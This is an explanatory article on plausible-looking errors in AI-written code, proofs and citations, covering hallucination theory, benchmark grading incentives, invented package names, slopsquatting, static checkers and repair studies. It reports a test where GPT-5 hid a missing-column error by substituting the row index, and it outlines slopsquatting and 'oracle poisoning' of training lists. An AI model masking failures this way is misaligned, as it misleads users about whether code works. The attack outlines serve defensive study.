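# Errors That Look Like Correct Output in AI-Written Code, Proofs and Citations

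## How a wrong output comes to look right

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Programmers use them to write code, researchers to find literature, lawyers to draft briefs, and mathematicians to prove theorems. Some of the results are wrong but look like correct work. This is usually called "hallucination", a word that mostly refers to invented facts. *Plausible error* is a better term for code and proofs. It means a wrong output whose surface form matches that of a correct one. *Surface form* is whatever a reader can judge without checking whether the output is true or works, such as naming style, layout, fluency, and tone.

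Suppose a model writes the Python line `settings = json.load_file("settings.json")`. A programmer sees a real module (`json`, which reads and writes a common data format) and a function name in the usual Python style. But the module has no `load_file`, so the program stops with an error when it reaches the line. It does have `load`, which takes an open file rather than a file name.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real example of fake references. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave another, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years are wrong, but each title belongs to the right field and sounds like a dissertation.

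The flawed proof comes from *Paper close reading*, a LessWrong post of April 2026. To solve x² + 2x − 1 = 0, a chatbot completes the square and gets (x + 1)² − 2 = 0. It takes roots to get x + 1 = ±√2, then concludes that x = 1 ± √2. The method is standard and every line is correct except the last, which should read x = −1 ± √2. Substituting 1 + √2 into the equation gives 4 + 4√2 instead of 0.

In the function and dissertation examples, the output names something that does not exist. In the algebra, each part looks sound but the whole does not follow. Output can also name something real but be wrong about what it does or says. For example, Python has a method called `rstrip`, and `"report.txt".rstrip(".txt")` appears to remove the file extension. But `rstrip` removes any trailing run of the listed characters, so the result is `repor`. The same code happens to give the right answer for `summary.txt`.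 The equivalent in law is citing a real judgment for a rule that it does not contain.

The boundaries between these faults are sometimes unclear. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts a real paper cited with the wrong year as real, but counts a real title attached to another paper's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists.

An *external check* tests an output against something other than the model or the reader's impression, such as a package registry, a compiler, a citation database, or a proof checker (a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules). A check that works well on one fault can be useless on another. Running the code exposes the `load_file` error immediately but misses the `rstrip` error on most file names. Looking up a reference can show that it does not exist, but not whether an existing work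 supports the claim. Even existence can be hard to establish. Naboulsi's automated lookup in bibliographic and case-law databases agreed with one person's blind labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because a missing record may only mean that the databases do not cover the work.

Readers who don't check an output judge it by its form. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers from several models over three rounds, and found that the raters relied more on surface cues as the tasks got denser. The tasks and rating forms also changed between rounds, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of density.

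### Why form is easier to learn than fact

Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, adjusts it to give high probability to the text in a very large corpus. The model gets more practice with patterns that recur. Author, title, venue and year appear in their usual order in every bibliography, and verbs and nouns joined by underscores appear in every Python library, but a particular dissertation title may appear only a few times or never.

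Kalai and colleagues give this a mathematical form. Take all the plausible strings on some subject, some valid and some erroneous, and use the model as a classifier: label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of erroneous strings. Then test the labels on a mix that is half valid training text and half random errors. Their theorem is

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid strings ÷ number of erroneous strings) − δ

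where δ measures miscalibration: the gap between the probability that the model puts on the strings above the threshold and the probability that the training text puts on them. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Suppose a person's birthday is absent from the training data and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. One date is valid and 364 are errors, each with probability 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all as errors. It is right about 364 of them and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test mix. The misclassification rate is therefore 1/2, δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model actually gives a wrong date 364 times in 365. For spelling, where the classifier hardly ever errs, the bound allows an error rate near zero. These calculations assume error-free training data, and real data should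 make the error rate higher.

Kalai and Vempala give a related result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). For facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses an old statistical idea that the more items a sample contains only once, the more it has probably missed. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), tested the result in controlled simulations and found that errors rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once.

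The theory fits references less well than birthdays. Authors, journals and other papers mention a publication repeatedly, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models often invent references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the theory published in *Nature*, instead attributes this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database does, even when the titles were in their training data. More coverage in the training data still seems to help. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard misinformation journal, mentions a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus, though the article calls the evidence "episodic".

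*Innovation* (2026) points out that in the original theorem, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the body of documents the training data comes from, whether or not it is true. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether prediction favors truth anyway, by training small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% of the relevant probability on the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from copying the frequencies in the data. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model showed no preference for the truth. Correct solutions were still preferred over one false rule of a different construction, and these are tiny models, so I would not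 rely on the exact numbers. But the results fit the general picture that models learn consistent errors about as easily as consistent truths.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Later training stages are supposed to remove such errors, but some survive, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading. If a correct answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, then a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is never lower than the score for "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

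Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each error subtracts one point, it scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

The incentive to guess is weaker for open questions than for multiple choice. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a blind guess beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test whatever the model has learned, while a guess on an open question helps only if the model has some signal above noise. A blind guess at a dissertation title will almost never be right, so right-or-wrong grading does little to reward inventing one, though it does nothing to discourage it.

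Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If an error loses 3 points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. They tested this on four frontier models with a simple safeguard in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would drop it. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard raised the score at every penalty they tried. This is good evidence about which grading rule rewards caution, but it isn't evidence that benchmarks caused the guessing.

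Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole diagnosis. They argue that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) has to continue the text and cannot detect internally when it has departed from the facts, so no reward can fix the problem and only an external validator can. Their claim about incentives seems too strong, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and models differ enormously in how often they produce it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, with "NA" as a permitted answer, and the share of answers that treated the species as real ranged from 0.5% to 92%. A low share alone doesn't prove good judgment, since a model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score. Ackermann and Emanuilov's case for external validation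 doesn't depend on the claim that incentives have no effect.

*Paper close reading* raises objections that matter more for code and proofs. The false step in the algebra is a slip of reasoning, which is hard to see as a guess made under uncertainty. The post also distinguishes facts missing from the model from facts the grader doesn't know, because a grader who can't spot a false answer may reward it even where the model could have produced the true one. Another objection is that the best models hallucinate less as their benchmark scores rise, even though training for benchmarks is supposed to cause hallucination. The post covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, and its author allows that the rest may hold answers. Some of the objections do have answers there, since the theory covers errors from a poor model as well as from missing facts, and the *Nature* version mentions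 automated graders that pass wrong answers in mathematics. The falling error rates are still hard to explain if grading is the main cause.

Wei Xing, writing on ScienceAlert, gives two commercial reasons to doubt the remedy. Users want confident answers, and estimating a model's certainty takes computation.

### Training and selection by approval or by a check

After pretraining, developers usually apply *preference training*. People, or a model standing in for them, compare answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training shifts the model toward answers that score well. Kalai and colleagues credit preference training with reducing some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Researchers disagree about whether it also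 makes the remaining errors more convincing.

People can't rate millions of answers, so developers train a *reward model* on a smaller set of human comparisons. The model scores an answer to a prompt, with higher scores for answers the raters would probably prefer, and that score is used as the training reward. If the raters did not look up the references they were comparing, their comparisons contain no information about which references exist, except what a reference's appearance reveals.

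A *verifiable reward* replaces the opinion with a mechanical check, such as whether the code passes its unit tests or the final number matches the answer key. The guessing problem can return, because a check that rewards only right answers gives nothing for abstaining. *KARL* (2026) found that right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy and eliminated abstention. Giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error often led models to abstain on every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had more success with moderate credit for "I don't know", which cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

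*Best-of-N selection* samples N outputs from a model, without changing the model, and keeps the one that a judge or check scores highest. Taking more samples raises the chance of getting a correct output, but also the chance that the check accepts a wrong one. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem and the check accepts one in ten wrong outputs. If the samples are independent, the check accepts at least one of ten wrong outputs about 65% of the time.

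How far to trust an accepted output depends on three quantities. Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, and f the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (many papers call this the false-positive rate). Then

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = (1 − a)f / [at + (1 − a)f]

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right 80% of the time, and that a check accepts 95% of correct outputs and a fraction f of wrong ones. If f is 0.1, then out of 100 outputs the check accepts 76 correct ones and 2 wrong ones, so about 2.6% of what it accepts is wrong. If f is 0.9, it accepts 18 wrong ones, and the share rises to about 19%, compared with 20% with no check. The share also depends on the model's accuracy. If f is 0.1 but the model is right only 20% of the time, about 30% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

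The fraction of errors that a check misses, f, depends on the kind of error. For a registry lookup, f may be close to 0 for references that do not exist and close to 1 for real references that do not support the claim. For a reader who judges by surface form, f is high for plausible errors almost by definition, because those errors look correct.

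## Package names that do not exist

A *package* is a bundle of code published for others to reuse, and a *registry* is a public server that stores packages under unique names. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. To get the imaging package Pillow, a Python programmer types `pip install pillow`. The `pip` program looks up the name on PyPI, then downloads and installs whatever package it finds there, along with any others that package needs. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, neither reviews a first upload, and a package can run its own code during installation.

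If a model writes an install command with an invented name, the registry returns a 404 ("not found") error and the installation fails. The model may instead write a program that imports a package that doesn't exist. The program then stops with an error about a missing module, and the programmer asks the model what to install. A coding agent, which runs commands itself, can go through all these steps without anyone reading the name.

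Reading a package's name might not help much in telling whether the package exists. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* describes models splicing familiar word parts into plausible names, mostly when a task calls for several new libraries at once. Looking the name up in a registry seems a much better test, because the registry either has the package or doesn't.

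### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of the problem in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models 19,200 Python prompts each, and gave 14 of those models the same number of JavaScript prompts, which produced 576,000 code samples in total. About half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

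The researchers collected package names from install commands, which appeared in about 7% of the outputs. They also asked the same model which packages the code needed and, separately, which would be useful for the original task. This produced 2.23 million package mentions, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from lists of every name on PyPI and npm in January 2024. The missing mentions included 205,474 different names. Because one code sample can lead to several mentions, the 19.7% doesn't mean that a fifth of the code samples contained an invented package.

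On average, 5.2% of the package names from the three commercial models, all in OpenAI's GPT series, did not exist, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26.12% and 35.71%.

To test whether the invented names were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Names that recur every time are more useful to an attacker than names that appear once, because they are predictable. Restricting the models to their more probable words slightly raised the rate of invented names. The persistent names seem to be the models' most probable continuations.

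Few of these names are misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name, while 48.6% differed from the nearest one by six or more. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages on npm. Most of the distinct invented names (81%) were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and got 199,840 generations, about 40,000 per model. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures. It reports both the share of package mentions that are invented and the share of generations that contain at least one invented name.

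| Model | Invented, % of mentions | Invented, % of generations | Python, % of mentions | JavaScript, % of mentions | No usable code, % of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 31.51 |

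GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per generation. Its rate per generation is low because it refused or returned no usable code on almost a third of the prompts, and an empty answer can't contain an invented package. Without those prompts, about 3.1% of its generations contain one, compared with about 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku also does better than Sonnet, the larger Claude model, and Churilov has no explanation for this.

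Churilov concludes that these models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024. That is probably about right, but the comparison is rough. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models for packages, and deliberately ignored import statements. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements and asked no follow-up questions. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates. The evidence that the gap between open and commercial models has closed comes from one open model, DeepSeek V3.2. Most open models of 2024 were much smaller, and small models are still in use.

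### Looking up the names

Churilov's earlier versions compared names with fixed lists from 2025, so a package published after the list came out counted as invented. The fourth version checks the live registries instead, under a plan Churilov wrote before the first lookup.

Churilov looked up each name in two separate services on November 7, 2026, and again the next day, at least 12 hours later. For PyPI, the services were two interfaces to the registry. For npm, they were the registry itself and an independent index of packages. A 404 counted as absent, a normal response as existing, and anything else, such as a server error, as unknown. A name was classified as absent only if both services returned 404 both times. If the services disagreed, the name was classified as unknown.

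This shows which packages existed in November, but the models wrote their code in April, so Churilov compares each existing package's creation date with the time of the generation. If the package is newer, the model invented the name and someone registered it afterwards; otherwise the name was real. Of the 2,464 names looked up, 2,257 were absent, 161 belonged to packages older than the generation, 25 belonged to newer packages, and 21 stayed unknown. The absent names and the newer packages together make 2,282 invented names.

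Many candidates were excluded before the lookup, including correct import names. A Python import statement names a module, which may have a different name from its package. For example, the computer vision package `opencv-python` provides a module called `cv2`. The statement `import cv2` is therefore correct, but a check that searches PyPI for a package called `cv2` could report it as invented. Churilov's earlier versions often made this mistake. The corrected count for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were import names of real packages. Import names were the largest correction for all five models.

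The remedy is a table that matches about 1,157 common import names to their packages. Rarer import names that differ from their package names are counted as invented, so the rates may still be slightly too high. The table doesn't apply to names in install commands, because `pip install` fetches whatever package has exactly that name.

The JavaScript figures have no such correction. They include four module names from the web framework Ember, which all five models produced. Schipper points out in *Slopsquatting* (2026) that these are valid imports, which Ember's main package supplies. An install command for one of them would fail, but a program that imports it can still be correct.

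Including the Ember modules, all five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up under 5% of the distinct invented names but 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or about 42%. More than half of the shared names are one character away from a real package name. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from the same tutorials, which often refer to packages by informal names, or that they apply the same naming conventions too widely. Either explanation would make it hard for one developer to remove these names by better training alone, and would explain why a second model is a poor check on the first.

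Raj and Sahu (2026) ran into this problem with two Llama models in *Names Can Hurt*. When the smaller model kept producing suspicious names, they passed the prompt to the larger one, and about 84% of the failures recurred. Models can recognize some invented names, though. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether each name in a mix of real and invented ones was a valid Python package, and three of the four answered correctly more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama tended to call everything valid.

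### Slopsquatting

An attacker can make an invented package name real by registering it. This is called *slopsquatting*, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular package names and wait for someone to mistype.

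The attacker puts ordinary programming questions to a model, collects the package names in its answers, and looks them up. Any name that returns 404 is available. The attacker publishes a malicious package under that name and waits for the model to recommend it to somebody else. Publishing costs nothing, and Churilov's test of five models cost about $1,160 in fees. A package published under one of the 104 shared names could reach users of four AI companies.

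The registries block some of these names. PyPI has a list of prohibited names and treats certain spellings as the same name. After Churilov sent an earlier version of the shared list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, they found that outsiders couldn't register some of the names. Outsiders can register 12 of the 16 npm names now on the list. The number for PyPI is unknown because the shared list has changed and Churilov hasn't had it reassessed.

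A registry lookup essentially never accepts an invented package name that nobody has registered, but it accepts the name every time once an attacker has published a package under it. Spracklen and colleagues rejected filtering by a master list of packages for this reason. They thought a curated list of known good packages would work better, but it would need constant updating.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 invented package names in Churilov's study. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the 25 registrations are not a count of attacks.

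The models also suggested at least 23 names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. It isn't clear that slopsquatting explains these cases. A name similar to a popular package's also attracts ordinary typosquatters, and the similarity could lead a model to suggest it. Either way, the models still recommend names that attackers have already used.

Churilov also has some accidental evidence on whether publishing invented names encourages attackers. Churilov meant to keep the list of shared names private but mistakenly put it in a public repository on April 30, 2026, where it stayed until November 7. As planned, the live check compared these names with unpublished names that four of the five models had invented. After matching for frequency and length, someone had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference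 of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With groups of this size, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may have noticed the list, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and the repository had one public copy. An attacker who can get the names from the models also doesn't need the list.

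Other evidence suggests that the attack can work. Spracklen and colleagues cite an experiment by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, who published a package under an invented name and found that people downloaded it and that other projects came to depend on it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. The packages installed a data stealer and a remote-control program, and had plausible names of the sort that models invent. The attackers could have made up the names themselves, so plausibility alone doesn't show that the names came from models.

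The wrong package can pass a lookup even without an attacker. Suppose a programmer wants to extract tables from PDF files and a model suggests `pip install tabula`. The package exists, but Schipper found that it formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`. Schipper also checked the 34 different packages that his coding agents had tried to install in August 2026. Only one lookup failed, for a package of his own that he had never published. An early version of his script had also picked up three ordinary English words from the agents' prose, including "both", and all three were registered names.

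Raj and Sahu tried to catch such cases by examining the package as well as the name. Their detector first checks whether the name returns a 404. If the package exists, a classifier uses ten features to judge it, relying mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub page. Of the 179 names the detector flagged, 90 existed on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have passed them. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the models' invented recommendations were already registered as lookalikes or poor-quality packages.

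That figure is probably too high, because the detector takes names from import statements as well as install commands. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for `pil`, but `import PIL` is the correct way to load Pillow, and PyPI ignores case in package names. The detector checks its table of import names only after a 404, and `pil` exists as an old package. Another 18 flags were for five names with the same problem, including `tabula`, which is the right name to import after installing `tabula-py`. So as many as 54 of the 90 flags could be for correct code. An attacker could also easily fake the classifier's main clues by adding a maintainer and a GitHub link.

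### Training with the registry as the source of truth

Checking every answer takes time, and someone has to set up the check. The alternative is to train the model not to invent names. Spracklen and colleagues tried this in their original study by retraining two models on 560,000 answers from the main experiment, after filtering out the invented packages. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, the share of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a standard coding test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

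Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, propose a more targeted method, *adaptive unlearning*. The model writes code for a prompt and then lists the packages it needs. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list and sorts the tokens (words or word fragments) of the answer into valid package names, nonexistent package names, and everything else. Training then minimizes

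loss = 1.00 × CE(valid names) + 1.25 × NPO(nonexistent names) + 1.00 × CE(everything else)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which falls as the model gives the tokens more probability. NPO is negative preference optimization, which falls as the model gives the tokens less probability than a reference copy of the model does. The last term keeps the rest of the model's output stable. Without it, the model's coding ability deteriorated badly and it sometimes went on writing without stopping.

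The method also needs new mistakes to correct. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of fresh samples, the model rewords the prompt but keeps the task the same. This is meant to keep the model from learning only which names to avoid for one wording.

In tests on two DeepSeek models, the share of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 27.75% to 6.13% for the 16-billion one. The smaller model's average coding score rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger one's dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%. For the smaller model, rewarding valid names alone or suppressing invented ones alone left the rate at about 12%, so both parts of the correction matter. The starting rates are high because the researchers chose 20 prompts that were especially likely to produce invented names. The 40 test prompts were new rewordings of the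 same 20 tasks, so the results show that the training carries over to new wording but are weaker evidence that it carries over to new tasks.

A more basic limitation is that the same PyPI list provides both the training signal and the final score. If the model replaces an invented name with a real but useless package, that counts as a success, as `tabula` would in the PDF example. The list also doesn't show whether a package contains the functions that the code calls. The coding tests offer some protection, but they mostly ask for short functions that need no outside packages.

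An attacker can exploit this dependence on the list by finding a name that a model often invents and registering it before the researchers copy the list. The name then counts as valid, so training makes the model more likely to recommend it. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this "oracle poisoning" and notes that nothing in the training process would reveal it. The researchers' solution is to audit the list for such registrations before using it.

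Poisoned names seem rare at present, based on Churilov's 1.1%, but that figure is an average over all invented names, most of which are of little use to an attacker. The 104 shared names make up about 42% of the invented mentions, so even a few well-chosen registrations could affect much of the training signal. Using an older copy of the list would exclude recent attacks, but it would also teach the model to avoid good packages released later. Any malicious package that has since been removed would still count as valid if it was online when the copy was made.

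## Invented functions and code that runs but does the wrong thing

Checking that a package or module exists doesn't catch an invented function such as `json.load_file`. Languages handle such a call differently. Go is a compiled, typed language, which means a compiler translates the whole program and checks what kind of value each part expects before any code runs. The nearest Go equivalent of the invented call is `json.LoadFile("settings.json")`. The compiler doesn't find `LoadFile` in Go's `json` package and stops with the message `undefined: json.LoadFile`. The program can't run until someone fixes the call.

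Python looks for the function only when it reaches the line. If that happens at startup, the programmer sees the error immediately. If the line handles a rarely used option, the program may work for months first. The surrounding code can also hide the error:

```python
try:
    settings = json.load_file("settings.json")
except Exception:
    settings = {}
```

The `except` line catches almost any error, including the one about the missing function, so the program starts with empty settings whatever the file contains.

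An invented option may cause no error. JavaScript's `fetch` function, which requests data from a web address, ignores options it doesn't recognize. The call `fetch(url, { timeout: 5000 })` appears to give up after five seconds, but `fetch` has no `timeout` option. The mistake shows only when a server is slow to answer. TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, rejects the option when it is written directly in the call. Python functions that accept arbitrary named arguments can hide the same mistake if they ignore the extra ones.

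### What each check examines

A compiler for a typed language has to work out what every name refers to, so it finds invented functions. It also checks the number and types of the arguments. In *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026), unresolved imports made up 12.1% of the compilation errors that coding agents produced in Rust, and unresolved names another 8.5%. Violations of Rust's strict type rules made up 32.6%. But a compiler doesn't check whether the program calls the right function for the job.

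A *type checker* does some of the same checks on Python code without running it. The best-known ones, Mypy and Pyright, use *type stubs*, files that list a library's functions with the types of their parameters and results. The stubs for `json` list no `load_file`, so a call to it is easy to catch. Wrong arguments are harder to catch. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that passes a list of pairs to `np.random.choice`, which picks random items from a one-dimensional list. The stubs don't specify the shape of the list, so both tools accept the call.

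A *linter* looks for suspicious patterns in code, such as a variable that the program never uses. Pylint, a popular linter for Python, builds a syntax tree of the program and applies predefined rules to it, as *ReCatcher* (2025) explains. Pylint has some rules for missing functions, but simpler linters check only names within the file. They would flag `jsn.load` if nothing defines `jsn`, but they would not flag the invented function `json.load_file`.

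Functions can also be looked up, like packages. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) builds a table of every public method in the official Android specification, including inherited ones, and looks up each call that a model writes. The lookup can show that a method exists and takes a whole number, but not that the program should call it.

Many faults survive all of these checks. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) sorts the hallucinations in AI-written bug fixes into nine categories. Three stop the program from compiling, but code with any of the other six still compiles, and the fault shows up only in tests or a close reading of the code. In one such case, Claude changed the right condition but used a real function in a way that kept the wrong relation between two types.

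### How often models invent functions and parameters

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran six models on DS-1000, Odex and BigCodeBench, three sets of Python tasks that require libraries. Depending on the model and the task set, 8.1% to 40% of the responses used library features that don't exist. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and three small open models, so current models probably do this less often.

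The measure is also rough. It counts any response that produces one of four kinds of error when run: a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute (such as `load_file`), or a wrong type. A type error can come from an ordinary mistake, and in a sample of cases the researchers read, they traced more than a third of those from Odex and BigCodeBench to unclear task descriptions. The measure also misses any invented option that a function silently ignores, because it produces no error.

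The tools the researchers tested detected between 14% and 85% of these errors by automatic scoring. A manual reading of 200 cases from each task set was less favorable to Mypy and Pyright, because they often flagged a program for an unrelated reason.

| Task set | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle without running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
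| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is the researchers' estimate of what a better tool of this kind could catch. Some errors depend on data the tool doesn't have, such as a column that mixes numbers and text.

The checkers do worse when all kinds of errors are counted. Pyright flagged only 20% of the faulty programs that GPT-4 wrote for BigCodeBench, and only about a third of the programs it flagged were faulty. A programmer who sees that many false alarms may well stop reading the warnings.

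The researchers also tried to prevent the errors by restricting small models to library calls that match the documentation. One task was to make a horizontal stem plot, a chart with a line drawn to each data point. Without the restriction, the model used a parameter called `use_line_collection`, which the researchers count as imaginary, although older versions of the plotting library accepted it. With the restriction, every parameter was valid, but the model still didn't make the plot horizontal.

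Newer studies suggest that models still invent functions even with better information about packages. *XREPOTEST* (2026) asked models to write tests for existing projects. In Go, giving them more context cut invented packages from 23.2% to 3.9% of the failures that involved invented or misused interfaces, while the share for invented functions rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. Because the shares add up to 100%, the share for functions could rise without models inventing more of them. With invented packages left out, it fell slightly, from about 93% to 89%.

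Access to a compiler helps much more. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), models that could compile their code and read the error messages produced 334 erroneous solutions, compared with 948 without a compiler. Errors from undefined references, such as calls to functions that don't exist, fell by 87%. Most of the error categories are ones that stop a program from building, so the result is weak evidence of whether the programs did the right thing once they ran. Current agents still make such errors. *GameSWE* (2026), which tests agents on modifications for video games, lists undefined symbols among the causes of 89 failed builds.

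Fixing an error message doesn't always fix the program. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to repair programs that had failed, giving it the programs and their errors. On DS-1000, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that gave correct answers rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. For the small model Gemma 2B, the share that ran rose by 31 percentage points and the share that was correct by 4. Most of the newly running programs were still wrong, but this doesn't show that o3-mini covered anything up, because some of them may have had a second mistake that the first one had hidden.

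### The missing column

Jamie Twiss, who runs the credit-risk company Carrington Labs, describes a repair that does cover something up in *AI Coding Degrades* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Twiss wrote a short program that loads a table with pandas, a Python library for data analysis, and then runs this line:

```python
df['new_column'] = df['index_value'] + 1
```

The table has no column called `index_value`, so Python stops with an error. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No change to the code can supply the missing data, so a good answer would be to point out that the column is missing or help the programmer look for it.

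GPT-4 did something of this kind in nine of its ten trials. In three, it ignored the request for code only and explained that the column was probably missing. In six, it added code to handle or report a missing column, and in the last it repeated the original program. GPT-4.1 printed a list of the table's columns in nine of ten trials, with a comment suggesting that the programmer check them. GPT-5 wrote this every time:

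```python
df['new_column'] = df.index + 1
```

Here `df.index` is the row index, which pandas numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on by default, so the new column contains 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever the data. If the programmer expected a price index that starts at 104.2, the first result should be 105.2, but the program gives 1. Twiss repeated the test on Anthropic's Claude models and found a similar trend, in which newer versions sometimes solved the problem and sometimes hid it.

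A type checker would normally accept both the original line and the replacement, because column names are in the data file, not the type stubs. The only automatic sign of the problem was Python's error message, which GPT-5's repair removed.

Ten trials are enough to show a difference on this prompt. Ten substitutions out of ten imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-5's true substitution rate on it was at least 69%. But all ten runs used one unusual question. The name `index_value` looks like a reference to the row index, so substituting the index may have been a reasonable guess about what the programmer meant. A column called `customer_income` would have no obvious substitute. The ban on commentary also penalizes models that follow it, since GPT-4 gave three of its good answers by breaking the rule. That only partly excuses GPT-5's result, because GPT-4.1 put its warning in a code comment.

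Some programmers who discussed the article thought that even basic test data would expose the mistake, and usually it would. If the test table has an `index_value` column containing 10, 20 and 30, the replacement gives 1, 2 and 3 instead of 11, 21 and 31. But if the column contains 0, 1 and 2, which are natural values for an index, the correct result is also 1, 2 and 3, so the wrong program passes.

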